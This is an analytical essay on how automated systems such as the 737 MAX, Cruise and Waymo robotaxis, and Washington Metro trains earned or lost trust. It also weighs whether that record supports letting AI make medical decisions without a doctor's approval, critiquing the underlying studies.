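The Boeing 737 had carried passengers for nearly 50 years when the MAX version entered service in 2017. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added a function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

In October 2018 a false sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The previous evening, another crew had faced the same malfunction on the same aircraft and saved the flight by switching off the motor that MCAS used. In March 2019 another false sensor reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which killed 157 people.

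The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Under that rating, the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic did not apply. Fifty years of safe flights by older 737s did not support Boeing's assumption, because those aircraft did not have MCAS.

The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by the time of its second fatal crash. At the fatal accident rate Airbus gives for jets of that generation, the chance of two or more such accidents in so few flights was about one in 400. The first crash alone could have been bad luck. But according to the congressional committee that investigated the crashes, FAA analysts estimated after the first one that the design could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA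 reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened before the fix was finished.

Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, with the FAA among the last. The FAA cleared it to fly again 20 months later, in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots had to train in a simulator, and the FAA inspected each newly built aircraft itself instead of delegating the job to Boeing. European and Canadian regulators did their own reviews, so they had evidently lost some trust in the FAA's approval too.

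All this was good evidence about MCAS, but it showed very little about how well Boeing's factories built the planes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car also hit her, which Cruise called unavoidable. The car's software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

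A law firm that Cruise hired found no proof that staff had meant to mislead regulators. Staff had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but connection problems stopped some officials from seeing it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended before the dragging, as Luu notes in a summary of the law firm's report. Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that General Motors was also a client of the firm and that the report does not describe General Motors' internal discussions.

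The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise lost its leaders and about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false record, as the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin recounts in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the omission was probably not the only reason.

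Cruise had updated the software within weeks so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. But the update could not restore trust in the company's other figures, because a regulator who learns that a company left out the worst part of one crash has reason to suspect that its other crash reports are incomplete too.

### Washington's trains

The Washington Metro opened in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves. In June 2009, one of them ran into a stopped train, killing nine people and injuring 80 (The GW Hatchet, 2025). Metro returned to manual driving. US accident investigators found in 2010 that a track circuit, part of the equipment that detects trains, had been faulty. They did not consider automatic operation the cause (Progressive Railroading, *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines*, 2025). Metro had therefore stopped using a part of the system that had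 worked, although a driver who can see a stopped train may sometimes brake in time.

Automatic operation returned to Metro's Red Line in December 2024. By April the line had recorded about 220 station overruns, in which a train stops past its mark, compared with 144 on the whole network in 2023. A safety watchdog advised Metro not to extend automatic operation yet. Metro's general manager replied that overruns were not a safety issue and that the 30 in April amounted to 99.99% reliability, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). His figure implies about 300,000 station stops, so overruns were rare, but the watchdog still had reason to care about the increase, just as aviation regulators watch for a rise in engine shutdowns.

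The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission approved automated trains on the Green and Yellow Lines in May 2025. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025) reported 25 overruns on those lines in their first ten days, compared with 40 on the Red Line. A commission engineer attributed the lower count to lessons from the Red Line. That seems likely, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 12, and the lines may not have made the same number of stops.

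The whole network was running automatically by mid-June. *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025), an announcement by WMATA, the agency that runs Metro, reported no red-signal violations by automatic trains since December. Operators stay in the cab and drive by hand in bad weather, near track workers and where trains in both directions share one track. In August, a failed track circuit forced trains to share a track. The commission replayed an hour of radio traffic to help check whether operators were following the rules, according to WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025).

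### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that requests came in faster than the assistants could answer.

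Slotkin points out that no Waymo crashed and nobody was injured. But according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 cars stalled, and people had to retrieve them in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

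CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for all its cities. If 1,500 cars needed help at once and each request took a minute to answer, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. The same staff could easily handle an ordinary day, when requests arrive at different times. Waymo therefore had little warning of the problem from more than 100 million driverless miles, because so many cars had not needed help at the same time.

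Experts disagree about the remedy. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants companies to prove that their cars could handle an earthquake. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over on their own and that regulators had caused trouble by requiring a data connection. A rehearsal with the connection switched off could help settle the disagreement.

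Waymo explained the stoppage within days and changed its software. But in January 2026 it refused to say how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. In March it apologised for being so hard to reach, but its representatives declined to tell the city how long cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each assistant.

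### What the public thinks

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Of those surveyed, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% were very or extremely comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who had not.

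Riding in a driverless car may make people more comfortable with the technology, but people who are already comfortable are also more likely to take a ride. Pew's figures imply that about 30% of the comfortable group had ridden in a driverless car, compared with about 3% of everyone else. If comfortable people had been nine times as likely to try one, that would explain the whole difference in comfort between riders and non-riders, even if no ride changed anyone's mind.

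Cox Automotive, which sells services to car dealers, asked robotaxi riders directly whether their view had changed, and 83% said it had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is better evidence that riding helps, though it relies on riders' memory of what they used to think. About a fifth of Cox's respondents had taken a robotaxi, four times the share in Pew's survey, so Cox's sample may have been unusually interested in cars.

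Waymo's growing record has not clearly persuaded the wider public. In a Gallup poll of October 2025, 13% considered driverless vehicles the safest option, down from 18% in 2018, the Miami Herald reported. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated trains had risen but comfort with robotaxis had fallen.

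San Franciscans see the cars every day and seem more positive. In a poll of 1,077 registered voters published in 2026, after the blackout, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% were negative, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Without answers to the same question from before the blackout, we can't tell how much the blackout reduced support.

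### Should companies design for feeling safe?

Slotkin argues that being safe and feeling safe are different, and that improving one does not necessarily improve the other. He notes that about 115 Americans die in road crashes on an average day, but on the day of the blackout the stalled robotaxis made the news.

Slotkin and Thomas Lee, a doctor who studies patients' experience of care, want driverless car companies to measure how safe people feel as carefully as they measure crashes, and to publish the results. Slotkin's model is the hospital, where patients cannot judge a surgeon's technique, so they judge what they can see. Lee told him that a used bandage on the floor often damaged patients' trust more than a clinical error did. In 2008 the US government began publishing surveys of patients' experience, and by 2012 it was tying hospitals' payments to the results.

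Ignoring how a safety device feels to its users can backfire. In 1974 US regulators required a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. It worked, but a heavy bag of groceries could set it off, and Congress banned the requirement within a year. Slotkin felt uneasy when his Waymo stopped behind a dumpster, even though he had defended the technology in *The New York Times* a month earlier. He never found out whether a remote assistant or the car had solved the problem. A message on the screen could have told him at almost no cost.

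Slotkin also campaigns for driverless cars. He and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians, urging governments to clear the way for them. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* notes that the study behind the letter, which found 85% fewer serious crashes, was by Waymo employees. Slotkin says neither he nor Topol is paid for this or has a financial interest in any driverless car company.

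His comparison of the blackout to a bandage on the floor is unconvincing, because stalled cars can delay an ambulance. People who saw rows of them had good reason to doubt that Waymo was ready for an emergency. A company could also make passengers feel safer with smoother braking and a calm voice without preventing any crashes. Surveys of how safe people feel are useful only if researchers compare the results with the actual risk and treat too much confidence as a failure, as well as too little.

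### When distrust is reasonable

Outsiders mostly see what a company chooses to publish, so its silence about a risk is also evidence. If half of all companies had reassuring figures and half had bad ones, and 80% of the first group published theirs but only 20% of the second did, someone who knew only that a company was silent should estimate an 80% chance that its figures were bad. Companies may also stay silent on legal advice or to protect trade secrets, which would lower that estimate.

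On this reasoning, distrust should vary with the claim. Waymo publishes its mileage, and outsiders have checked its crash rates, so dismissing those figures out of hand would be unreasonable. Doubting that the company could handle an earthquake is much more reasonable while it withholds how many cars each assistant covers.

Critics also have interests at stake, including the Uber and Lyft drivers who protested outside the San Francisco hearing because they fear for their jobs. But many other people also want the data. In a poll by the group SAVE-US in three Texas cities, 80% to 83% of respondents wanted companies to report every collision to the government, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards*. Slotkin and the other signatories also want all companies to follow standard reporting rules, so the two sides agree on more than the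 argument over the blackout suggests.

### What brought these systems back

The 737 MAX and Washington's trains returned to service under a regulator's watch, after public disclosure of what had gone wrong, an outside investigation, and a repair aimed at the cause it found. The other cases suggest why each step was needed. AECL had no outside investigation and confidently repaired the wrong part. Cruise repaired the right fault, but by then it had lost the regulators' confidence.

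Waymo's trouble on freeways shows the value of monitoring a system after it returns to service, because a regulator can act on a failed repair before anyone is hurt. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars because some had driven into construction zones, and it changed their software. In November three of its cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, California. The state's DMV then banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the recent incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

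A system can have permission to operate without having the public's trust, and no survey tracked opinion before and after each of these events. Some evidence from medicine suggests that candour helps. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Slotkin reports that claims and lawsuits then fell, but a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

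The more common a fault was, the more a monitored return to service can prove about its repair. If a fleet used to enter construction zones once every 100,000 miles, 300,000 miles without an incident would show, by the rule of three, that the repair had helped. A large fleet can drive that far in a day. The MAX had crashed about once in 250,000 flights, so the same test would have taken 750,000 passenger flights. Regulators therefore had to judge the new MCAS mainly by its design and tests before letting the MAX fly again.

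## Does the record of autopilots and driverless cars support autonomous AI in medicine?

Autopilots and driverless cars earned whatever trust they have in their own fields. Some doctors and investors now cite them as a reason to let AI make medical decisions without a doctor's approval.

### From a foggy runway to a diagnosis

One doctor was aboard an airliner that landed itself in almost no visibility. The doctor wrote that the safety of the 140 people on board had not depended on human intervention, because the stakes were too high and the machine was better, and asked how long it would be before medicine handled "the trickiest diagnosis" the same way. Lazarus, who teaches psychiatry at Temple University, quoted the passage in January 2026 to disagree with it.

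The full argument has five steps:

1. Machines already do some dangerous tasks better than people.
2. Society accepted this once the machines' record was clear.
3. AI now matches or beats doctors at the mental work of medicine.
4. A doctor who checks a better AI adds more errors than she removes.
5. Requiring a doctor's approval will therefore cost lives.

Machines do some dangerous tasks better than people. Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and autopilots can land in fog too thick for a pilot to land by hand. But the fog landings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the pilots could not see the runway, while the autopilot had a radio beam from the airport to follow. In clear weather, pilots still make most landings by hand.

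Society mostly did not wait for a clear record before allowing autopilots and driverless cars. British regulators approved automatic landing based on component tests, simulations and calculations, because no airline could have made 30 million landings first. Waymo built most of its record while carrying passengers. Advocates of medical AI could fairly argue that medicine should not have to wait for a long record either, but medicine would then need some equivalent of aviation's component data and its ban on single points of failure.

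Doctors' mistakes already kill patients. If AI working alone made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors, more patients would die each year its use was delayed, but adopting it too early would also cause deaths if it made more. The conclusion depends on whether AI outperforms doctors and whether doctors' checks make its performance worse.

Lazarus objects mainly that diagnosing a patient differs from landing a plane. An automatic landing has a fixed destination, known limits and predictable physics, whereas a patient's condition changes, and the patient and doctor may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. He also asks who would answer to a patient if an AI missed her cancer because its training data contained too few people like her. He prefers to compare the doctor to a pilot who knows when to question the instruments.

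His point about disputed goals is strong, and no improvement in accuracy would answer it. But he goes too far in claiming that medicine has no moment when the human should step aside because the machine sees better. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without human approval, since no doctor could arrive in time.

### The case for AI alone

The most prominent version of the argument appeared in the medical journal JAMA on 17 August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) answer that it probably will, at five tasks:

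- eliciting medically relevant information from the patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at all five, and expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills by relying on them. They reject the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care, while AI alone becomes medicine's "economy class".

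Their most controversial claim is that AI alone will also beat doctors who use AI. They cite the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding people to an AI that outperformed them usually made the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. They attribute these results to algorithm aversion, which is strongest among experts, and to the loss of skill. They also compare medicine to chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017.

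Chess is an unusually favourable comparison because a chess program can play millions of games and learn the undisputed result of each one. Feedback in medicine is seldom that quick or clear.

Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they say that doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Yet radiology is a field where AI has some of its best evidence. Topol, in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, considers the interpretation of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and one that randomised trials have validated. Images may be harder for AI than conversation, but AI may also look stronger at the other tasks because researchers have tested it less severely there.

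The article predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, but it does not claim that hospitals could safely remove doctors today.

At least two of its four authors could profit if the prediction comes true. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early backer of OpenAI, which made several of the models in the cited studies. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. It also objects that JAMA's press release called this opinion article a "peer-reviewed study".

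*Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, by Vinod Khosla and a co-author, makes a claim that the oncologist Vinay Prasad finds plausible. Prasad answers the objection about financial interest by saying that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. Such an interest can still influence which studies authors choose and how they describe them. The article calls for experiments that put AI in control, but it describes the company of Khosla's son, in which Khosla has invested, as one where doctors supervise AI assistants.

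### Where the numbers come from

The best-known comparison in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) is between GPT-4 alone, which scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors using GPT-4, who scored 76%. The figures come from a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. The article says the scores are for "real patient cases", but everyone in the trial worked from written descriptions. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors, 24 of them still in training, each had an hour to work through up to six cases.

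Doctors without GPT-4 scored 74%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, and access to GPT-4 made no measurable difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but graders awarded points for reasoning, so it did not necessarily diagnose 92% of the patients correctly. GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who did not have it by an estimated 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30, so its true advantage could be very small or very large.

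This trial is also weak evidence against requiring a doctor's approval. A doctor who signs off an AI's draft accepts or corrects a finished answer, but the doctors in this trial consulted GPT-4 as they liked, and some may have asked it poor questions. A follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, considered the possibility that doctors lacked skill in prompting and tested a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. In another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors made treatment decisions about five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. That result shows that doctors can benefit from AI, but not that a doctor with AI does better than AI alone.

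The article also reports that Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot, chose appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated encounters, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. The encounters match the design of *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), whose first version had 149 scenarios. In that study, actors played patients in a text chat without knowing whether they were talking to a doctor or AMIE, and specialists then judged the consultations. The 90% is therefore probably the share of treatment plans that specialists approved of, and none of the plans were used to treat real patients.

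The doctors chose appropriate treatment only 37% of the time, probably because few doctors are used to diagnosing strangers by typing to them. If that were their usual rate, medicine would be in a terrible state. According to the study, its results should not be taken as representative of usual practice.

AMIE has since been tested with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), where it took their histories by text before their urgent care appointments. Nobody had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. About 100 patients took part, so by the rule of three, up to 3% of such conversations could still need a safety stop.

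Another cited result is that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, which means its first choice was wrong in about 150. Twenty internal medicine doctors, tested on 302 of those cases, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 15.9%. The figures appear to come from *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), which used teaching cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive, so the results are weak evidence of how o3 would perform on the sore throats and bad backs that fill a clinic.

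How researchers score such cases also matters. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78% of cases, but put it first in only 52%. A doctor can make good use of such a list, but an AI working alone has to act on it and may treat the patient for whatever comes first.

Finally, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, at 19% lower cost. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The savings were also simulated, because a program called the Gatekeeper answered requests for tests from the published case, or made up a result if the case did not include one.

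OpenAI has replaced GPT-4, o1-preview and o3 since these studies. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. They have some reason to still count older models' successes, because a better model will probably also beat doctors at a task where an old one did, and an old model's failure is only weak evidence that its successor will fail. But this reasoning applies only to average ability, since a new model may make rare, dangerous mistakes that the old one did not.

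### Who prepares the case?

A reader's comment under Prasad's article raises an objection that applies to nearly all these studies. An expert had assembled each case, checked it and removed the contradictions before the AI saw it. Real medical records are messier. The commenter describes one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

The comparison with automatic landing is more apt than its critics admit, but not in the way its advocates intend. An autopilot can land in fog because the airport has installed and tested a radio beam for it to follow. In the diagnostic studies, the AI relied on a written case in the same way. Ordinary clinics have no equivalent, since patients forget symptoms and old mistakes stay in the file.

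The objection also changes the meaning of the finding that doctors add little to AI. If the facts of a case are already correct, a doctor has no errors in them to catch. She might add much more in a clinic, where she can examine the patient or question the record. This is plausible, but the commenter offers no experiment that measures how much more.

The same doubt applies to the error rates. In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that doctors can introduce errors when they correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. He would almost certainly be right at that level, but none of the studies above found accuracy close to it. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor who corrects 60% of its errors improves the result as long as she overrides fewer than 6.7% of its correct answers, which many doctors could probably do.

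### Better processes and better outcomes

Even a fair comparison of diagnoses would not show whether patients do better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on the experience of hospital quality improvement to reply to the JAMA article. Hospitals spent decades measuring processes, such as whether doctors had followed a guideline, and learned that a better process does not always lead to better care. Most of the evidence for AI is also about processes. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

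A large gain in diagnostic accuracy could help few patients. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 100 more patients out of every 1,000 than doctors do. Of those 100, perhaps 60 would have received the right diagnosis at a second visit, before the delay did any harm, and another 20 cannot afford treatment. If treatment works for half of the remaining 20, only ten patients out of every 1,000 are better off.

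If AI reduced treatment failure from 10% to 9%, treatment would fail for 10 fewer patients in every 1,000, which would be well worth achieving. Researchers would need about 13,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so a smaller trial that finds no effect on outcomes doesn't show that there is none.

Researchers who study driverless cars count crashes, which are themselves the harm, so they don't have to work out whether fewer crashes lead to some further benefit. Researchers still have to establish how medical AI tools affect health, according to Angus (2025), a report from a JAMA summit on AI.

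### Keeping the doctor in charge

The American College of Physicians says AI should have only a supportive role in clinical decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted a similar policy in June 2026. According to the AMA's summary, AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker".

The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published in the same week as the JAMA article, gives doctors five lasting responsibilities: to preserve trust through human connection, exercise clinical judgment, lead changes in medical practice, oversee technology and advance the profession. It also says the aim is not to preserve every task doctors do today, and that doctors should help decide where human oversight "remains essential". This seems to leave room for tasks where oversight is not essential.

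The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, is less open to autonomous AI. He told Axios that doctors have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). Probably few would, but chest pain in an emergency room is among the hardest cases for an autonomous system, so their reluctance is weak evidence against using one for a routine prescription. Whyte also wrote that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but that medicine "is not a collection of tasks". That reasonably describes a doctor's whole job, but a rule requiring a doctor's signature applies to one task at a time.

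The AMA has interests too, because it represents doctors whose income and authority are at stake. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey of about 2,700 doctors, 66% said they valued their own autonomy more than an AI's clinical efficacy. In its framework, the AMA disputes none of the measured results and sets no level of performance at which an AI could work alone.

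Ong and colleagues, who include clinicians and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, want doctors to think of AI as a "digital copilot" instead of an autopilot. The doctor would remain in command and the AI would contribute consistency and precision. They report that patients in a large multinational survey preferred this arrangement. They also say that developers and hospitals should share responsibility with doctors.

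The name "copilot" is a little misleading, because a human copilot is a qualified pilot who can land the aircraft if the captain collapses. An AI copilot in that sense would have to be able to work alone in an emergency. The proposal also assumes that a human and an AI together will do better than either alone, which the 106 experiments did not find on average. But Ong and colleagues want hospitals to measure how well doctors perform without AI and how often doctors and the AI agree. Hospitals that did this would learn where the partnership works, and perhaps where the AI would do better alone.

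### How medicine compares

Aviation's lessons apply to medical AI to the extent that it shares the features that made aviation's record informative. The table compares those features across automatic landing, Waymo's cars and the general-purpose AI systems in the JAMA article.

| Feature | Automatic landing | Waymo's cars | General medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded conditions | Equipped runways and wind limits | Approved areas and roads | Few firm limits |
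| Prompt, visible failure | Within seconds | Usually at once | Often after months or years, if ever |
| Counted exposure | Official accident reports and flight data | Published miles and reported crashes | Little public data linking use to harm |
| Agreed human benchmark | Accidents per landing | Crashes per mile, with disputed details | No reliable rate of misdiagnosis |
| Stable versions | Largely the same for years | Frequent updates | New models within months |
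| Independent investigation | A permanent national agency | Federal agencies, for some incidents | Fragmented |
| Clear liability | Fairly clear | Fairly clear when no driver is aboard | Unsettled |

The lack of firm limits is a serious problem for language models. Ong and colleagues point out that automatic landing systems have certified wind limits and standard alerts, whereas a language model can give a false answer that sounds authoritative. They consider it an open question whether engineers can keep such a model within clear limits. A company can use ordinary software to restrict the model to one disease or one drug, but then the company is no longer offering a general doctor.

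Slow feedback may be an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 consultations a day and misses one more cancer per 10,000 consultations than doctors would. If each missed cancer takes a year to come to light, the chatbot will have missed about 365 additional cancers before anyone learns of the first. Someone would then have to connect that patient's cancer with a conversation a year earlier and notice that there were other cases like it.

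Frequent new versions make this problem worse. By the rule of three, 30,000 consultations without a serious error would show that such errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000. The chatbot would reach that number in three days, so unlike an airliner, it is used enough to build a record quickly. But if the company releases a new model every four months and researchers need a year to learn what happened to the patients, every result will describe a model that the company has already replaced.

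Comparing AI with doctors is also harder than comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Emanuel concedes that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and he wants studies to find out. Analysts disagree about Waymo's human benchmark, but they start from police records of millions of crashes. Without similar data on doctors, we can't tell whether an AI that errs in 5% of cases would be much better or much worse than current care.

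Liability is less clear in aviation and driving than Lazarus suggests. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the operator pleaded guilty and the company faced no criminal charge. The same could easily happen in medicine. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify her decision, and the patient may suffer if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop in this way shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

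Removing the doctor could therefore make liability clearer if the law held the company responsible. The company would then have a strong reason to count its AI's mistakes, because it would have to pay for them.

### Tasks that come close, and tasks that don't

Adjusting insulin for type 2 diabetes is fairly similar to an automatic landing. It involves one drug and one goal, and a blood glucose reading soon shows whether the dose was too high or too low. A 2023 randomised trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite tested a voice-based AI on this task. Patients using the AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. Reaching the right dose is still a process in Ranji's sense, but it is much more closely tied to the patient's health than a score on a written case.

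Some anaesthesia systems adjust the dose of a drug automatically while monitors show its effect on the patient. Ong and colleagues compare these systems with aviation, because the clinician has to know their limits and take over if the patient's readings go outside them. Britain already measures how accurately its human graders read photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease, so a hospital could compare a program with them on the same photographs.

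Renewing a prescription for a patient whose condition is stable also comes fairly close, and Utah is testing this in pilot programs. The main danger is that the patient's condition is no longer stable and nobody has noticed. When asked where AI that prescribes drugs should start, 74% of doctors in the prescribing survey chose cases with standard treatment guidelines, and 55% chose decisions about whether to continue a current therapy.

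Managing high cholesterol is a harder case. Guidelines are clear and a blood test shows whether treatment has lowered cholesterol, but the aim is to prevent heart attacks that may be decades away. Cholesterol therefore serves as a proxy for heart attacks, much as minor crashes do for road deaths. An AI could reach every cholesterol target and still do harm if it overlooked a side effect or another disease.

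Diagnosing a patient who is tired and losing weight is much less like flying or driving. There may be hundreds of possible causes, she may not have mentioned the important clue, and a wrong answer can look right for months. Deciding whether a frail patient should have an operation is even less like them, because the best choice depends on what she wants.

Three of the five tasks in the JAMA article are too broad to place on this scale. Listing possible diagnoses, for instance, might mean recognising shingles from a typical rash or finding the cause of a fever that three specialists could not explain. An AI could be ready to recognise shingles years before it is ready to diagnose such a fever.

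### What one field's record can show about another

One system's reliability record can support trust in another to the extent that the two share parts, methods and conditions. The long record of older 737s was no evidence that MCAS, flight-control software added to the 737 MAX, was safe. A medical chatbot shares far less with an autopilot than the MAX did with older 737s, so the autopilot's record gives little reason to trust the chatbot.

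People who draw this analogy also tend to leave out the failures. If automatic landing and Waymo count as evidence for autonomous machines in general, then Cruise's robotaxi, Uber's test car and the Therac-25, a medical machine, should count too. Together, these cases suggest that some autonomous systems do very well and others kill people, so they give a regulator little idea of what to expect from the next one.

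Aviation and driving provide good evidence that machines should sometimes be allowed to make life-or-death decisions without a person's approval. They also show how regulators can grant that authority gradually as a machine proves reliable, just as they gradually let twin-engine airliners fly farther from airports over the oceans. A health regulator could similarly let an AI adjust insulin doses within a narrow range, count the patients whose blood sugar fell too low, and widen the range if there were few.

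Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat medicine as a single task. Lazarus starts from medicine's hardest problems, which he rightly calls ambiguous and deeply human, and concludes that a human should never step aside. But the difficulty of advising a dying patient isn't evidence about whether an autonomous system can be trusted to dose insulin, and neither is the success of automatic landings.

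Requiring a doctor to approve everything also harms patients who cannot see one. Regulators compared Garmin's emergency system with an aircraft that nobody could fly. Similarly, for a patient who would otherwise wait months for an appointment, the fair comparison may be with no care. An AI somewhat worse than a doctor might still help that patient, though this would not justify giving it to someone whose doctor is available.

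## What reliability record does clinical AI have of its own?

An autopilot's record gives little reason to trust a medical chatbot, so clinical AI needs a record of its own. Some narrow systems already adjust insulin or diagnose eye disease without a clinician approving each decision, and their records are fairly good. Systems that use language models have much less evidence behind them, and Utah is trying to collect more through pilot programmes.

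### Pumps that set the insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. They can die within days if they get too little, or fall unconscious within hours if they get too much. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump. Users still have to tell most of these systems about meals, but nobody approves each change in dose.

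Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested one such system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. The 112 people who used it spent 61% of the time in the target glucose range before the trial and 71% during it. Among 56 people with an ordinary pump and a sensor, the figure stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but the 112 users' six months amounted to only 56 years of use in total. By the rule of three, such episodes could happen up to about five times a year for every 100 users.

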